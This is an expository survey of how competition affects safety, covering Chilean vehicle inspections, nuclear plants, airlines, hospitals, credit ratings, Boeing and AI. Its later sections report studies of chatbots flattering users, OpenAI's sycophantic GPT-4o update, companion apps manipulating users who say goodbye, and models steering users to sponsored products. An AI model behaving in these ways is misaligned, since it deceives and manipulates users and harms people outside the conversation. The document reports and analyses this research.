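Economists cannot randomly assign competitors to industries, so they use natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a new competitor's entry, takes the place of random assignment. For example, when a government licenses a second firm in one town but not in the next, researchers can compare the firms that gained a rival with those that didn't. Unlike laboratory experiments, these involve real managers and real money, but the events often change several things at once.

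### Smog checks in Chile

Cars in Chile have to pass a yearly inspection once they are two years old. Private stations charge a fee to do a smog check of the exhaust and a safety check of the brakes, lights and steering. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, so most drivers want a pass whatever state the car is in. A false pass therefore benefits both the driver and the station, but it imposes an external cost on the people who breathe the exhaust, who are not the station's customers.

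*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines how Chilean vehicle inspection stations respond when a rival enters. The transport ministry decides how many firms may operate in each town and selects them by public tender. It added firms in 13 of the 63 markets outside Santiago, mainly where the number of cars had grown. These markets were not chosen at random, but growth in the number of cars is no reason for the same car to pass more easily. Using records of over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, the paper tracks individual cars at the same station before and after a rival entered, and compares them with cars in towns where the number of firms had not changed.

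After a rival entered, the chance that a car passed at the existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points, with smog and safety checks each contributing about 5. Before entry, 90 percent of cars had passed the smog check, so stations with a new rival failed only about half as many cars for smog as before. The rise began about six months before the rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to be known for easy passes by then. The estimates are smaller and noisier without a separate time trend for each station, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

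### Why the second firm matters most

The ministry fixes prices through the tender, and stations may not advertise or sell repairs. A station can therefore attract drivers with little besides its location, a short queue and lenient inspections. Suppose two stations share 100 drivers and charge 20 per inspection. A lenient station passes every car, which has an expected cost of 3 per car because the ministry may find out and revoke the station's right to operate. If only one station is lenient, it draws 60 drivers, and the other 40 prefer the shorter queue at the honest station. The entries are a station's profit, ignoring its other costs.

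| | Rival is honest | Rival passes every car |
|---|---|---|
| Station is honest | 1,000 | 800 |
| Station passes every car | 1,020 | 850 |

Each station does better by passing every car, whatever the other does, and both end up with 850 instead of 1,000. A single firm that owned both stations would earn 2,000 by being honest and 1,700 by cheating, since its drivers have nowhere else to go. These figures follow from the model of Barahona and colleagues, in which a slightly higher cost of cheating (between 3.33 and 4 per car) would let both stations stay honest as long as each trusted the other to do the same. Both would gain from this understanding, but in practice stations seem not to have reached it.

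Adding more stations has less effect, because the first two are already lenient. It could even reduce cheating. If there were ten stations and nine of them passed every car, the tenth could stay honest and still attract about 9 of the 100 drivers because its queue would be short. It would earn 183, compared with 170 if it also passed every car.

For cars 15 to 20 years old, estimated pass rates were about 6.0 percentage points higher with two firms than with one, 6.8 points higher with three, and 9.1 points higher with four or more. Most of the increase came with the second firm, which could explain why earlier studies in California and New York, where stations already had many rivals, found so little. As Barahona and colleagues report, Hubbard (1998) found that California stations with a rival in the same small postal area passed 80.2 percent of cars, and the rest passed 78.4 percent. Bennett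 and colleagues (2013) found that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised pass rates in New York by less than 0.1 points. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has about ten inspection firms, they found almost no effect there either. Hubbard also found that state officials in California rejected more than twice as many cars as private stations did, so the small effect of an extra rival did not mean that the stations were honest.

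The finding that the second firm matters most is less secure than the rest of the result. Only two of the 13 markets, Vallenar and Los Andes, went from one firm to two. The other 11 already had at least two, yet entry raised pass rates by nearly 10 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with a third firm making little difference.

### Dirty air and working brakes

Air-quality monitors provide a separate check on the pass rates. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent in the markets that gained a firm. That estimate comes from only 17 markets, seven of which had a new entrant, and it fades toward zero after two years. It also looks too large. Barahona and colleagues calculate from emissions readings that vehicles outside Santiago emit 18.6 percent more than they would if every market had a single firm. An increase of about that size could raise total pollution by 20 percent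 only where vehicles cause nearly all of it. The true effect is probably smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero if stations fail only half as many dirty cars as before.

Road accidents did not detectably increase, although stations had become just as lenient about safety. Drivers have good reason to repair bad brakes even if their car passes inspection, but not to repair a dirty exhaust. This fits the idea that competition does the most damage where the harm falls on outsiders. But accidents have many causes, and a modest increase could have gone undetected.

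Drivers gained little from the extra competition. Inspections became 26 percent shorter, which may reflect better service or less thorough inspection. Government inspectors' weekly reports show no improvement in matters such as cleanliness and signs.

### A monopoly on a short leash

Barahona and colleagues recommend one vehicle inspection firm per market. Unlike a typical monopolist, the firm has to win its position at auction, usually for ten years, and may not charge more than its winning bid. Government agents make unannounced visits to stations about once a week, and the ministry rotates them so that they don't grow friendly with the staff. Between 2015 and 2024 the ministry revoked seven concessions, three of them because the firm had issued certificates without inspecting the cars. Firms still compete for the right to serve each market, an arrangement that the English reformer Edwin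 Chadwick proposed in 1859. Ireland and Portugal already run their inspections this way, and Spain mostly does.

In Santiago, each dollar spent on smog checks now prevents about $3.60 of harm. Barahona and colleagues estimate that this would rise to $5.90 with a single operator. They assume that a monopolist in a city of seven million would be as honest as monopolists in small towns, which nobody has tested. They also suggest that the city could keep several firms by assigning each driver to a station and taxing drivers who switch. Stations would then have no reason to be lenient, because they could not attract their rivals' customers.

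### Nuclear plants that lost their regulated prices

Electricity reform in the United States tested the concern that competition would lead owners of dangerous plants to neglect them. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell at wholesale market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under regulated prices.

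Safety didn't get worse at the reactors that changed hands, and it may have improved. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all declined relative to the other reactors, though the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The plants also ran more, and Hausman cites an estimate by Davis and Wolfram that generation increased by 10 percentage points.

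Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so every day of operation is profitable. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs its owner $480,000. A utility with guaranteed cost recovery has less to lose from a shutdown. The explanation also depends, as she stresses, on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise an owner could keep earning while the plant became more dangerous.

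The improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (*Energy Economics*, 2019), Lei and Tsai repeated part of the analysis, looking only at emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was not significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded with a two-page comment in the same volume. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign that safety deteriorated, which is informative because many people had predicted it would.

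Neither side can learn much about disasters from its data. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year. Fifty reactors would then have about a 5 percent chance of at least one in ten years. If competition doubled the danger, the chance would be about 10 percent, and there would most likely be no severe accident either way. Researchers therefore have to assume that small and large accidents rise and fall together. That is doubtful where they have different causes. Owners also have different incentives to prevent them, because their liability for a catastrophe is limited. Hausman adds that the owner of a plant close to retirement has few future profits to protect and might put off repairs.

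Regulatory scrutiny also seems to matter. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of how American reactors were licensed, finds that reactors with longer reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, though it holds under many statistical controls.

### Airlines after 1978

The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978 but continued to regulate safety. As it prepared for competition in electricity, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a study of US airlines and railways and of British nuclear power. The resulting report, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, published in 2001, notes that price deregulation did not extend to safety in any of the three industries.

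Savage (2003) reports in *Deregulation and Safety* that large airlines' fatal accidents per flight kept falling after deregulation in 1978 at about the same rate as before, apart from a bad spell around 1989 and 1990. Technology was improving throughout, so the trend could conceal some damage from competition. Airlines that entered in the first years after 1978 were about as safe as established ones, but those that entered in the early to mid-1990s were not. ValuJet, the best known of these later entrants, had grown quickly and stopped flying in 1996, when a crash near Miami led investigators to serious operating and maintenance problems. Savage also describes financial distress as a danger, because a firm close to bankruptcy can save on maintenance now and may no longer exist to pay for a crash later.

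Savage finds that airlines, trucking and railways all needed more safety enforcement after deregulation, partly because there were more firms and partly because firms entered and left the market faster. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees airline safety, had cut staff at about the time of deregulation and later found it had too few. Britain's nuclear inspectorate hired more staff before privatization but still had to add a new license condition after plant operators cut their workforces sharply and relied more on contractors.

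The largest effect on safety may have been on the roads, which a comparison of airlines alone would miss. Cheaper tickets led people to fly instead of drive, and Savage and a colleague estimated that this prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year between 1978 and 1988.

There is less evidence on how the number of airlines affects safety than on how the freedom to set fares does. Sleiman (2021), in *Aviation Economics*, finds that passengers in American airline accidents between 1995 and 2018 suffered fewer injuries when the market was more concentrated, and suggests that airlines reinvest part of their extra profit in safety. But aircraft improved during the same years that airlines merged, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Sleiman also measures how badly accidents hurt passengers rather than how well airlines prevent accidents, which is their main safety task.

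### Hospitals and the price of a patient

In health care, the effect of competition on quality seems to depend on how prices are set. If a public insurer pays every hospital the same fee for an operation, hospitals can't attract patients by charging less, so they have to compete on quality. If hospitals negotiate their prices, one that cuts costs can undercut its neighbors, and patients may not notice if the cuts lower quality.

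The studies reviewed in Schneider's *Can Competition Save Your Life?* mostly suggest that hospital competition improves quality when prices are fixed but can harm it when prices are negotiated. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays fixed fees, and Kessler and McClellan (2000) found that its heart attack patients were more likely to die where hospitals faced less competition. In the 1990s, British hospitals negotiated prices with purchasers of care, and Propper and colleagues (2004, 2008) found that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths after heart attacks. Death rates were harder to see than waiting times, so hospitals apparently shortened waits at the expense of survival. Later estimates for England, after fixed national prices had replaced negotiation, favored competition. Other studies in the review found no significant effect on quality.

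Schneider's own data cover 109 Californian hospitals that performed heart bypass surgery in both 2003 and 2007. Deaths after surgery fell more where competition had increased, though the result is only borderline significant. By then California required all of these hospitals to report their death rates, which may have helped because patients and doctors could compare the rates.

Fixed prices alone do not make competition safe. When firms cannot compete on price, they compete on whatever else customers want. Heart patients want to survive, but the owner of an old car at one of Chile's inspection stations, where prices are also fixed, wants a certificate.

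### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, borrowers have paid for most ratings, while investors use them free of charge. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. A third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this difference to study how the two older agencies reacted.

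Where Fitch's share was larger, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less informative about the borrower's risk of default. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, companies that Standard & Poor's considered risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it considered sound when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn attribute the decline to the reputation mechanism that Klein and Leffler described, since a competitor makes an agency's future business less valuable. That mechanism is weak for ratings in any case, because it may take ten or twenty years to learn whether a bond's rating was right.

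The finding has not held up in every test. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that the established agencies rated governments more generously as Fitch expanded but more strictly as DBRS, another newcomer, did. It also finds that regulatory pressure weakens the tendency to inflate ratings.

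Competition between rating agencies may have improved the ratings of insurers. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which these ratings became more informative after Standard & Poor's challenged A.M. Best, until then the only agency rating insurers. They also mention stock analysts, whose work seems to improve with competition. Investors who use the analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and can see within months whether they were right. Who pays and how soon errors become visible may therefore matter more than the number of agencies.

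### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling plane. Boeing answered in 2011 by fitting new engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s, because developing a new aircraft would have taken years longer. Boeing promised airlines that their 737 pilots could fly the new model, the 737 MAX, without expensive simulator training.

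The 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The original version relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. After sensor failures, the software caused the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

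The FAA had certified the plane, but it had long delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had pressured Boeing to save time and money, that the employees doing the checks had conflicts of interest, and that the FAA's oversight had failed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

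Competition with one strong rival, Airbus, was enough to create a race, so high concentration did not give Boeing the patience that a firm with market power can in theory have. The prospect of losses did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes either, though the grounding that followed lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing around $20 billion. Airlines that wanted to switch to Airbus would have had to wait years for a plane. The case shows that a duopoly under a respected regulator can fail when the regulator relies on the firm to check itself, but a single case can't show that a market with four manufacturers would have been safer.

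### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

| Industry | Who bears the harm | Can customers see it? | Price | Public safety check | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog checks, Chile | People nearby | Yes, but they gain from laxity | Fixed | Frequent, but cheating is hard to detect | Harmful |
| Nuclear plants, US | Owner for outages, the public for disasters | Power buyers have no need to | Market | Strict | None clear, or helpful |
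| Airlines, US | Mostly passengers | Rarely before a crash | Market | Strict | No clear break in the trend |
| Hospitals, fixed fees | Patients | Partly | Fixed | Varies | Mostly helpful |
| Hospitals, negotiated fees | Patients | Waiting times more than deaths | Negotiated | Varies | Mixed |
| Credit ratings | Investors | After years | Paid by the borrower | Light until after 2008 | Harmful or none |

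Competition worked best where a safety failure soon cost the firm money, either because customers noticed or because a regulator stopped operations. It worked worst in smog checks, where customers wanted lenient inspections and the people harmed by the pollution had no part in the sale. Concentration alone does not explain these differences. In a town with one inspection firm, certificates were honest, but a ministry also capped the firm's price and could take its business away.

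The six rows differ in many other respects, and the studies measure different things. In nuclear power and air travel, the reforms mainly deregulated prices, while in Chile they added firms. The pattern is therefore a reasonable guide to where safety problems may arise, but it is a poor basis for predicting how large they will be.

### From smog checks to AI

Some AI failures, like reactor outages, hurt the company responsible. If a model deletes a client's files or stops working for an afternoon, its developer quickly loses business, so competition should make developers more careful. Other failures give customers what they want. A customer who wants a fraudulent email or a fake intimate image prefers the developer with the weakest safeguards, just as the owner of an old car prefers a lenient emissions-testing station. If Chile is a guide, most of the damage to safety comes with the first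 few rivals. The model market has four to eight serious developers and is well past that point, so a merger or two would probably not make them much more cautious.

Having a single AI developer would not reproduce the Chilean remedy either. Chile's monopolists perform a routine test on equipment that changes slowly, and if one of them cheats, the ministry can hire another firm to do the same job. Nobody has auctioned the right to build the most capable model, capped its price or arranged for a replacement. The reassuring record of reactors and airlines also comes from industries in which inspectors could shut down a plant or ground a fleet, so it isn't evidence of how competition affects safety where no authority has such power. Even an authority with that power could not shut down open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

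The closest parallel to rating agencies is the outside evaluators that some AI developers invite to test their models. An evaluator that depends on the developer for fees or access may lose its next contract by being strict, and if its verdict concerns a rare catastrophe, years may pass before anyone can tell whether it was right. Having more evaluators would then make it easier for developers to find a lenient one. Developers can also refuse testing altogether, since an evaluator can hardly test an unreleased model without their cooperation. American companies issuing bonds lack that option, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays.

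A single evaluator would remove the temptation to compete on leniency, but it may overlook problems that a second team would find, as a second agency seems to have done in insurance. Smog checks don't carry this risk because engineers know how to measure exhaust, whereas nobody yet has a settled test for whether a model will deceive its users or help with a weapon. It may be better to keep several evaluators and not let the developer choose among them, much as Barahona and colleagues suggest assigning drivers to stations. Duflo and colleagues (2013) found support for this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

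## Field studies of manipulation by platforms and chatbots

Competition protects users from manipulation only if they notice it, object and leave, because only then does a rival gain by treating them better. The owner of an old car in Chile knows that a lenient inspection station is selling an easier pass, but someone who opens an app for five minutes and puts the phone down an hour later may not know what kept her there. On social media, many users notice and object but stay. Chatbot users can leave far more easily, but they often miss the manipulation or even like it.

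### Paying for less social media

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a field experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. More than half felt they used their phones too much.

The economists paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the earlier use had partly been habit. Other participants received a feature that let them set daily time limits, which the app enforced. Although the feature was optional, 89 percent used it, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average,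 people would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

Allcott and colleagues use these results and a model of habit to estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. They estimate the resulting loss at about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to its users, so people can overuse a product and still gain from having it. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment predates the spread of short videos, so the share could be quite different today.

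These users noticed a problem and would pay to fix it, though *Digital Addiction* (2022), the original paper on the experiment, finds them partly unaware of how weak their self-control is. A platform has little reason to sell them the fix. The limits saved each person nearly 8 hours over three weeks, so the $4.20 they would pay comes to about 55 cents an hour. A platform funded by advertising would gain from offering limits only if it earned less than that from an hour of a user's attention. An outside firm could sell the limits without losing advertising revenue. But Allcott and colleagues guided people through the setup, and they expect a smaller effect without that help.

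### A trap that nobody can leave alone

Poor self-control explains only part of why people stay on social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers had real stakes because a student might later receive a randomly chosen offer that matched them. The entries are averages for current users.

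| Who gives up the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, with other participants on campus also asked to quit for money | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

If a TikTok user's well-being is set at zero when nobody on campus has the app, the average user's well-being is −24 when everyone has it. If she quits alone, it falls by another 55 to −79, apparently mostly because she misses what everyone else is seeing. She therefore stays, although she would be better off if everyone quit together.

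A rival app that treated its users better would face the same problem. The average user would give up TikTok for it only if it were worth more than $55 to her before her friends had joined. If everyone switched at once, she would be better off with any app worth more than −$24 to her, even one she mildly disliked. She could also use both apps, but then TikTok would lose little and have no reason to change.

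The size of the trap is uncertain. About 60 percent of TikTok users would pay something to switch it off for everyone, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent would pay and 57 percent would prefer a world without it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), a fuller paper by the same economists, reports that only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. A general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result, because only 5 percent wanted a world without map apps.

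Such a trap also means that a platform can attract users by investing in ways to make life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of TikTok hiding comments from anyone without an account. They doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would help by itself, because people in their data who used several platforms were also trapped. A way for users to leave together would help. Some of the researchers have founded a company that organizes group breaks from social media, which gives them a stake in the finding.

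### Flattery that users prefer

Users don't lose contact with friends when they switch from ChatGPT to Claude, and card data show that customers switch often. They could therefore leave a chatbot that exploits them, but it is uncertain whether they would notice the exploitation and mind it. The best-studied case is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average.

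The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends, which harms the other party to the quarrel, who never chose the chatbot. Users called the flattering version "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the non-flattering one.

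The other chatbot in this comparison had instructions to treat the user's behavior as unjustified, so the experiment shows only that people prefer agreement to blame. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. A clear majority, 54.6 percent, preferred the one that agreed, mainly because they felt it understood them. The remaining 45 percent are still a large market for a developer that wants to offer something else.

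Any harm may arrive too slowly for users to connect it with the product. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who talked to a flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users who feel this dissatisfaction are more likely to blame their friends than the chatbot.

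In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), users' ratings of AI answers rose as the answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell once the praise became heavy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were more satisfied with an ordinary chatbot (4.41) than with a strictly objective one (3.76) or with flattering ones. Competition for approval therefore seems to limit flattery, but at a level well above zero.

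People are more likely to notice a chatbot's flattery when they are asked to judge it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) easily told flattering chatbots from plainer ones when asked to rate them. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of 24 novices solving problems with a chatbot's help, most missed the difference, and several of those who sensed one attributed it to things like tone or formatting.

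### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI in effect ran a field experiment on its customers when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

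In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had happened. Among other changes, it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check. The small share of users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

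This is unusually good evidence because it comes from a real product and the company had no interest in making itself look bad. OpenAI's measures of what customers wanted had favored the worse product. Any developer that competes for users and relies on similar measures would face the same pressure. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so the pressure does not depend on advertising revenue.

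OpenAI did reverse the GPT-4o update quickly after users ridiculed it in public, and no regulator could have acted within three days. But the flattery that users objected to was too obvious to miss. Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with users too readily, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before the update. Public pressure can also work in the other direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested at losing the warmer model, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery, and even there only about 9 percent voiced serious concern.

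### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for manipulation, such as claims that the chatbot would suffer if the user left.

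The rate of manipulation was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never used manipulative tactics. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, and it sold no paid extras at the time. Flourish shows that an app can operate without such tactics, but not that users choose it for that reason.

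De Freitas and colleagues measured how well the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 people. On average, people stayed for 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell from the chatbot, 98 seconds if it said it had one more thing to tell them, and 63 seconds if it described grabbing their arm. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment played no measurable part. Three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they wanted to go.

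Another experiment asked 1,137 people how likely they would be to quit an app that replied in each of these ways. On a 100-point scale, the neutral farewell scored 46 and the reply with the grabbed arm scored 74. The curiosity hook, which had held people longest, scored 43, no worse than the neutral reply. Participants were reacting to a single imagined exchange, so real users might tire of the hook after a week. If they don't, competition will eliminate the clingy chatbots and keep the ones that manipulate more skillfully.

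About a third of the apps' manipulative replies used coercion or emotional neglect, the two tactics that most made people want to quit, so the companies do not seem to have learned yet which tactics drive users away. The audit recorded what the apps wrote but not why, and some of this behavior may be an accident of training chatbots on romantic drama. Other research suggests that the commercial motive is growing. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) treats some companion apps' conversation limits as a step toward charging for attachment, and *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a chatbot that invoked "the love that we shared" to keep a user talking.

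### Advertising inside the answer

A chatbot can work an ad into its advice, whereas a page of search results shows ads in their own space. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that did this and tested it on 179 people, some of whom saw labels on the ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads, and they rated the answers with unlabeled ads higher. Once they learned about the ads, they called them manipulative and intrusive. An honest competitor therefore gains no advantage among users who don't know about the ads.

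Models also tend to comply when an operator wants to steer its customers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, gently nudged by their instructions, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Adding a short request for a table to the user's message cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. However, only users who already suspect the chatbot will think to ask for one.

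The large developers have announced milder practices than the ones these researchers tested. In early 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans. It promised to label the ads, place them below the answer and keep them from influencing what the model writes. Google had already put ads in its search engine's AI answers. Anthropic, by contrast, bought Super Bowl commercials to announce that Claude would stay free of ads. Users can see whether an ad is labeled, but they can't check whether advertisers influence an answer, so they have to rely on the company's word or on outside audits for that.

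### When restraint sells

Anthropic's campaign is one of several examples of firms competing on restraint. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, points out that Apple made apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' products, and that most people refused when the question was clear. Apple earns most of its money from devices and Anthropic from subscriptions and business customers, so neither gives up much by turning against advertising. Users may benefit more from a rival with a different source of income than from another rival with the same one.

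Users sometimes leave a platform over trust. In January 2021, Facebook's WhatsApp told users to accept new terms on data sharing. Its competitor Telegram reported 25 million new users within three days, and WhatsApp postponed the change by three months. It then made the change and kept most of its roughly two billion users. Many people had installed a second app without deleting the first, as one would expect if their friends had stayed.

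### Whether more rivals make it worse

INET's essay argues that more competition would do harm here. Targeted advertising relies on profiling people, and the essay cites a finding by the UK competition authority that firms without it earn about 70 percent less. A firm that respects its users therefore falls behind its competitors, and another TikTok would mean one more company trying to keep people hooked. The 70 percent figure supports the argument less than it seems to, because a monopolist would also earn more by profiling people. Concentration has not prevented the practice either, since three companies took more than half of the world's advertising revenue outside China in 2023.

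A better argument depends on where a platform's added viewing time comes from. Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day on each of two video apps, and autoplay would add 10 minutes to one of them, 4 from sleep and 6 from the other app. A company that owned both apps would gain only 4 minutes. A company that owned just the app with autoplay would gain all 10, so it would have more reason to add the feature. It would also have more to lose, because users who dislike autoplay could switch to its rival. If fewer than about 9 percent of users left, autoplay would be more attractive to the competing company than to an owner of both apps. If more than 14 percent left, autoplay would lose money and the company would drop it.

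Nobody has measured that percentage in a real market, or compared how much platforms exploit their users when rivals are few and when rivals are many. The percentage is probably low for social media, given the payment the students wanted for quitting TikTok while their peers stayed on it. It should be higher for chatbots, which are easy to leave, as long as the manipulation is as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery was. It could be close to zero for a curiosity hook or an unlabeled ad, however many rivals there are.

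## Audits of discrimination

Unlike a chatbot user, who can change products, a job applicant cannot switch away from the software that an employer uses to score her. Competition can still protect her if unfair treatment costs the employer money, which depends on why the employer or the software treats people differently.

### When prejudice costs money

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker argued that competition between firms would drive out discrimination in the long run. As Black (1999) explains in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, employers in Becker's model have a "taste for discrimination", meaning that they give up profit to hire the kind of people they prefer. Suppose men and women do a job equally well, but so many employers prefer men that men earn 50 and women 45. A firm with 100 male workers pays 5,000 in wages, while a rival with 100 female workers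 pays 4,500 and can charge less. The first firm must change its hiring or lose business. A monopolist has no such rival, so it can keep discriminating for as long as its owners accept lower profits.

The encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* lists factors besides average prejudice that affect discrimination, including differences between employers and the relative size of the minority. If unprejudiced firms offer a tenth of all jobs and the minority makes up a twentieth of the workforce, everyone in the minority could in principle work for those firms at full pay.

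Becker's argument does not extend to prejudice among customers or colleagues. Ulearngo's textbook page *Competitive Markets and Discrimination* points out that a manager who treats minorities fairly may lose prejudiced customers and workers. In that case, competition penalizes the fair employer. The page also notes that discrimination against African Americans persisted in the US market economy for the century before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Many states required segregation by law during that period, so it is not a clean test of Becker's argument.

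Discrimination can also save employers money when judging applicants by group averages is cheaper than assessing each one. Suppose it costs 10 to replace someone who leaves within a year, and 20 percent of women but only 10 percent of men leave that soon. The expected replacement cost is 2 for a woman and 1 for a man. If finding out who plans to stay costs 3 per applicant, the employer saves money by preferring men, although 80 percent of the women would have stayed. Software trained on past hiring can learn to do the same even if nobody at the company is prejudiced.

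### Banks that lost their protection

Until the mid-1970s, American regulations limited banks' ability to enter new markets. States gradually lifted these limits over the next 25 years, and *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan 2001) compares bank employees' pay before and after. Men's wages fell by about 12 percent after deregulation and women's by 3 percent, so women's pay rose by about 10 percent relative to men's (0.97 / 0.88 ≈ 1.10). The protected banks had apparently shared their extra profits with employees, with most of the money going to men.

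The pay gap between women and men narrowed here, but women did not earn more than before. The wage figures also can't show why banks had favored men. Prejudice would explain it, but so would men holding the jobs with the most bargaining power.

Black's article describes another test, based on import competition. Firms in already competitive industries could not have afforded to discriminate, so new imports should narrow the pay gap mainly in concentrated industries. Black and Brainerd (2004) found that pattern in American manufacturing. Both results support Becker where discrimination costs the employer money, but they provide little evidence about discrimination that saves money.

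### Who sees a job advertisement

Competition on advertising platforms can itself create a disparity in who sees an advertisement. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries and asked the platform to show it to both sexes. Over 20 percent more men than women saw it. Lack of interest did not explain the gap, because women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click on it.

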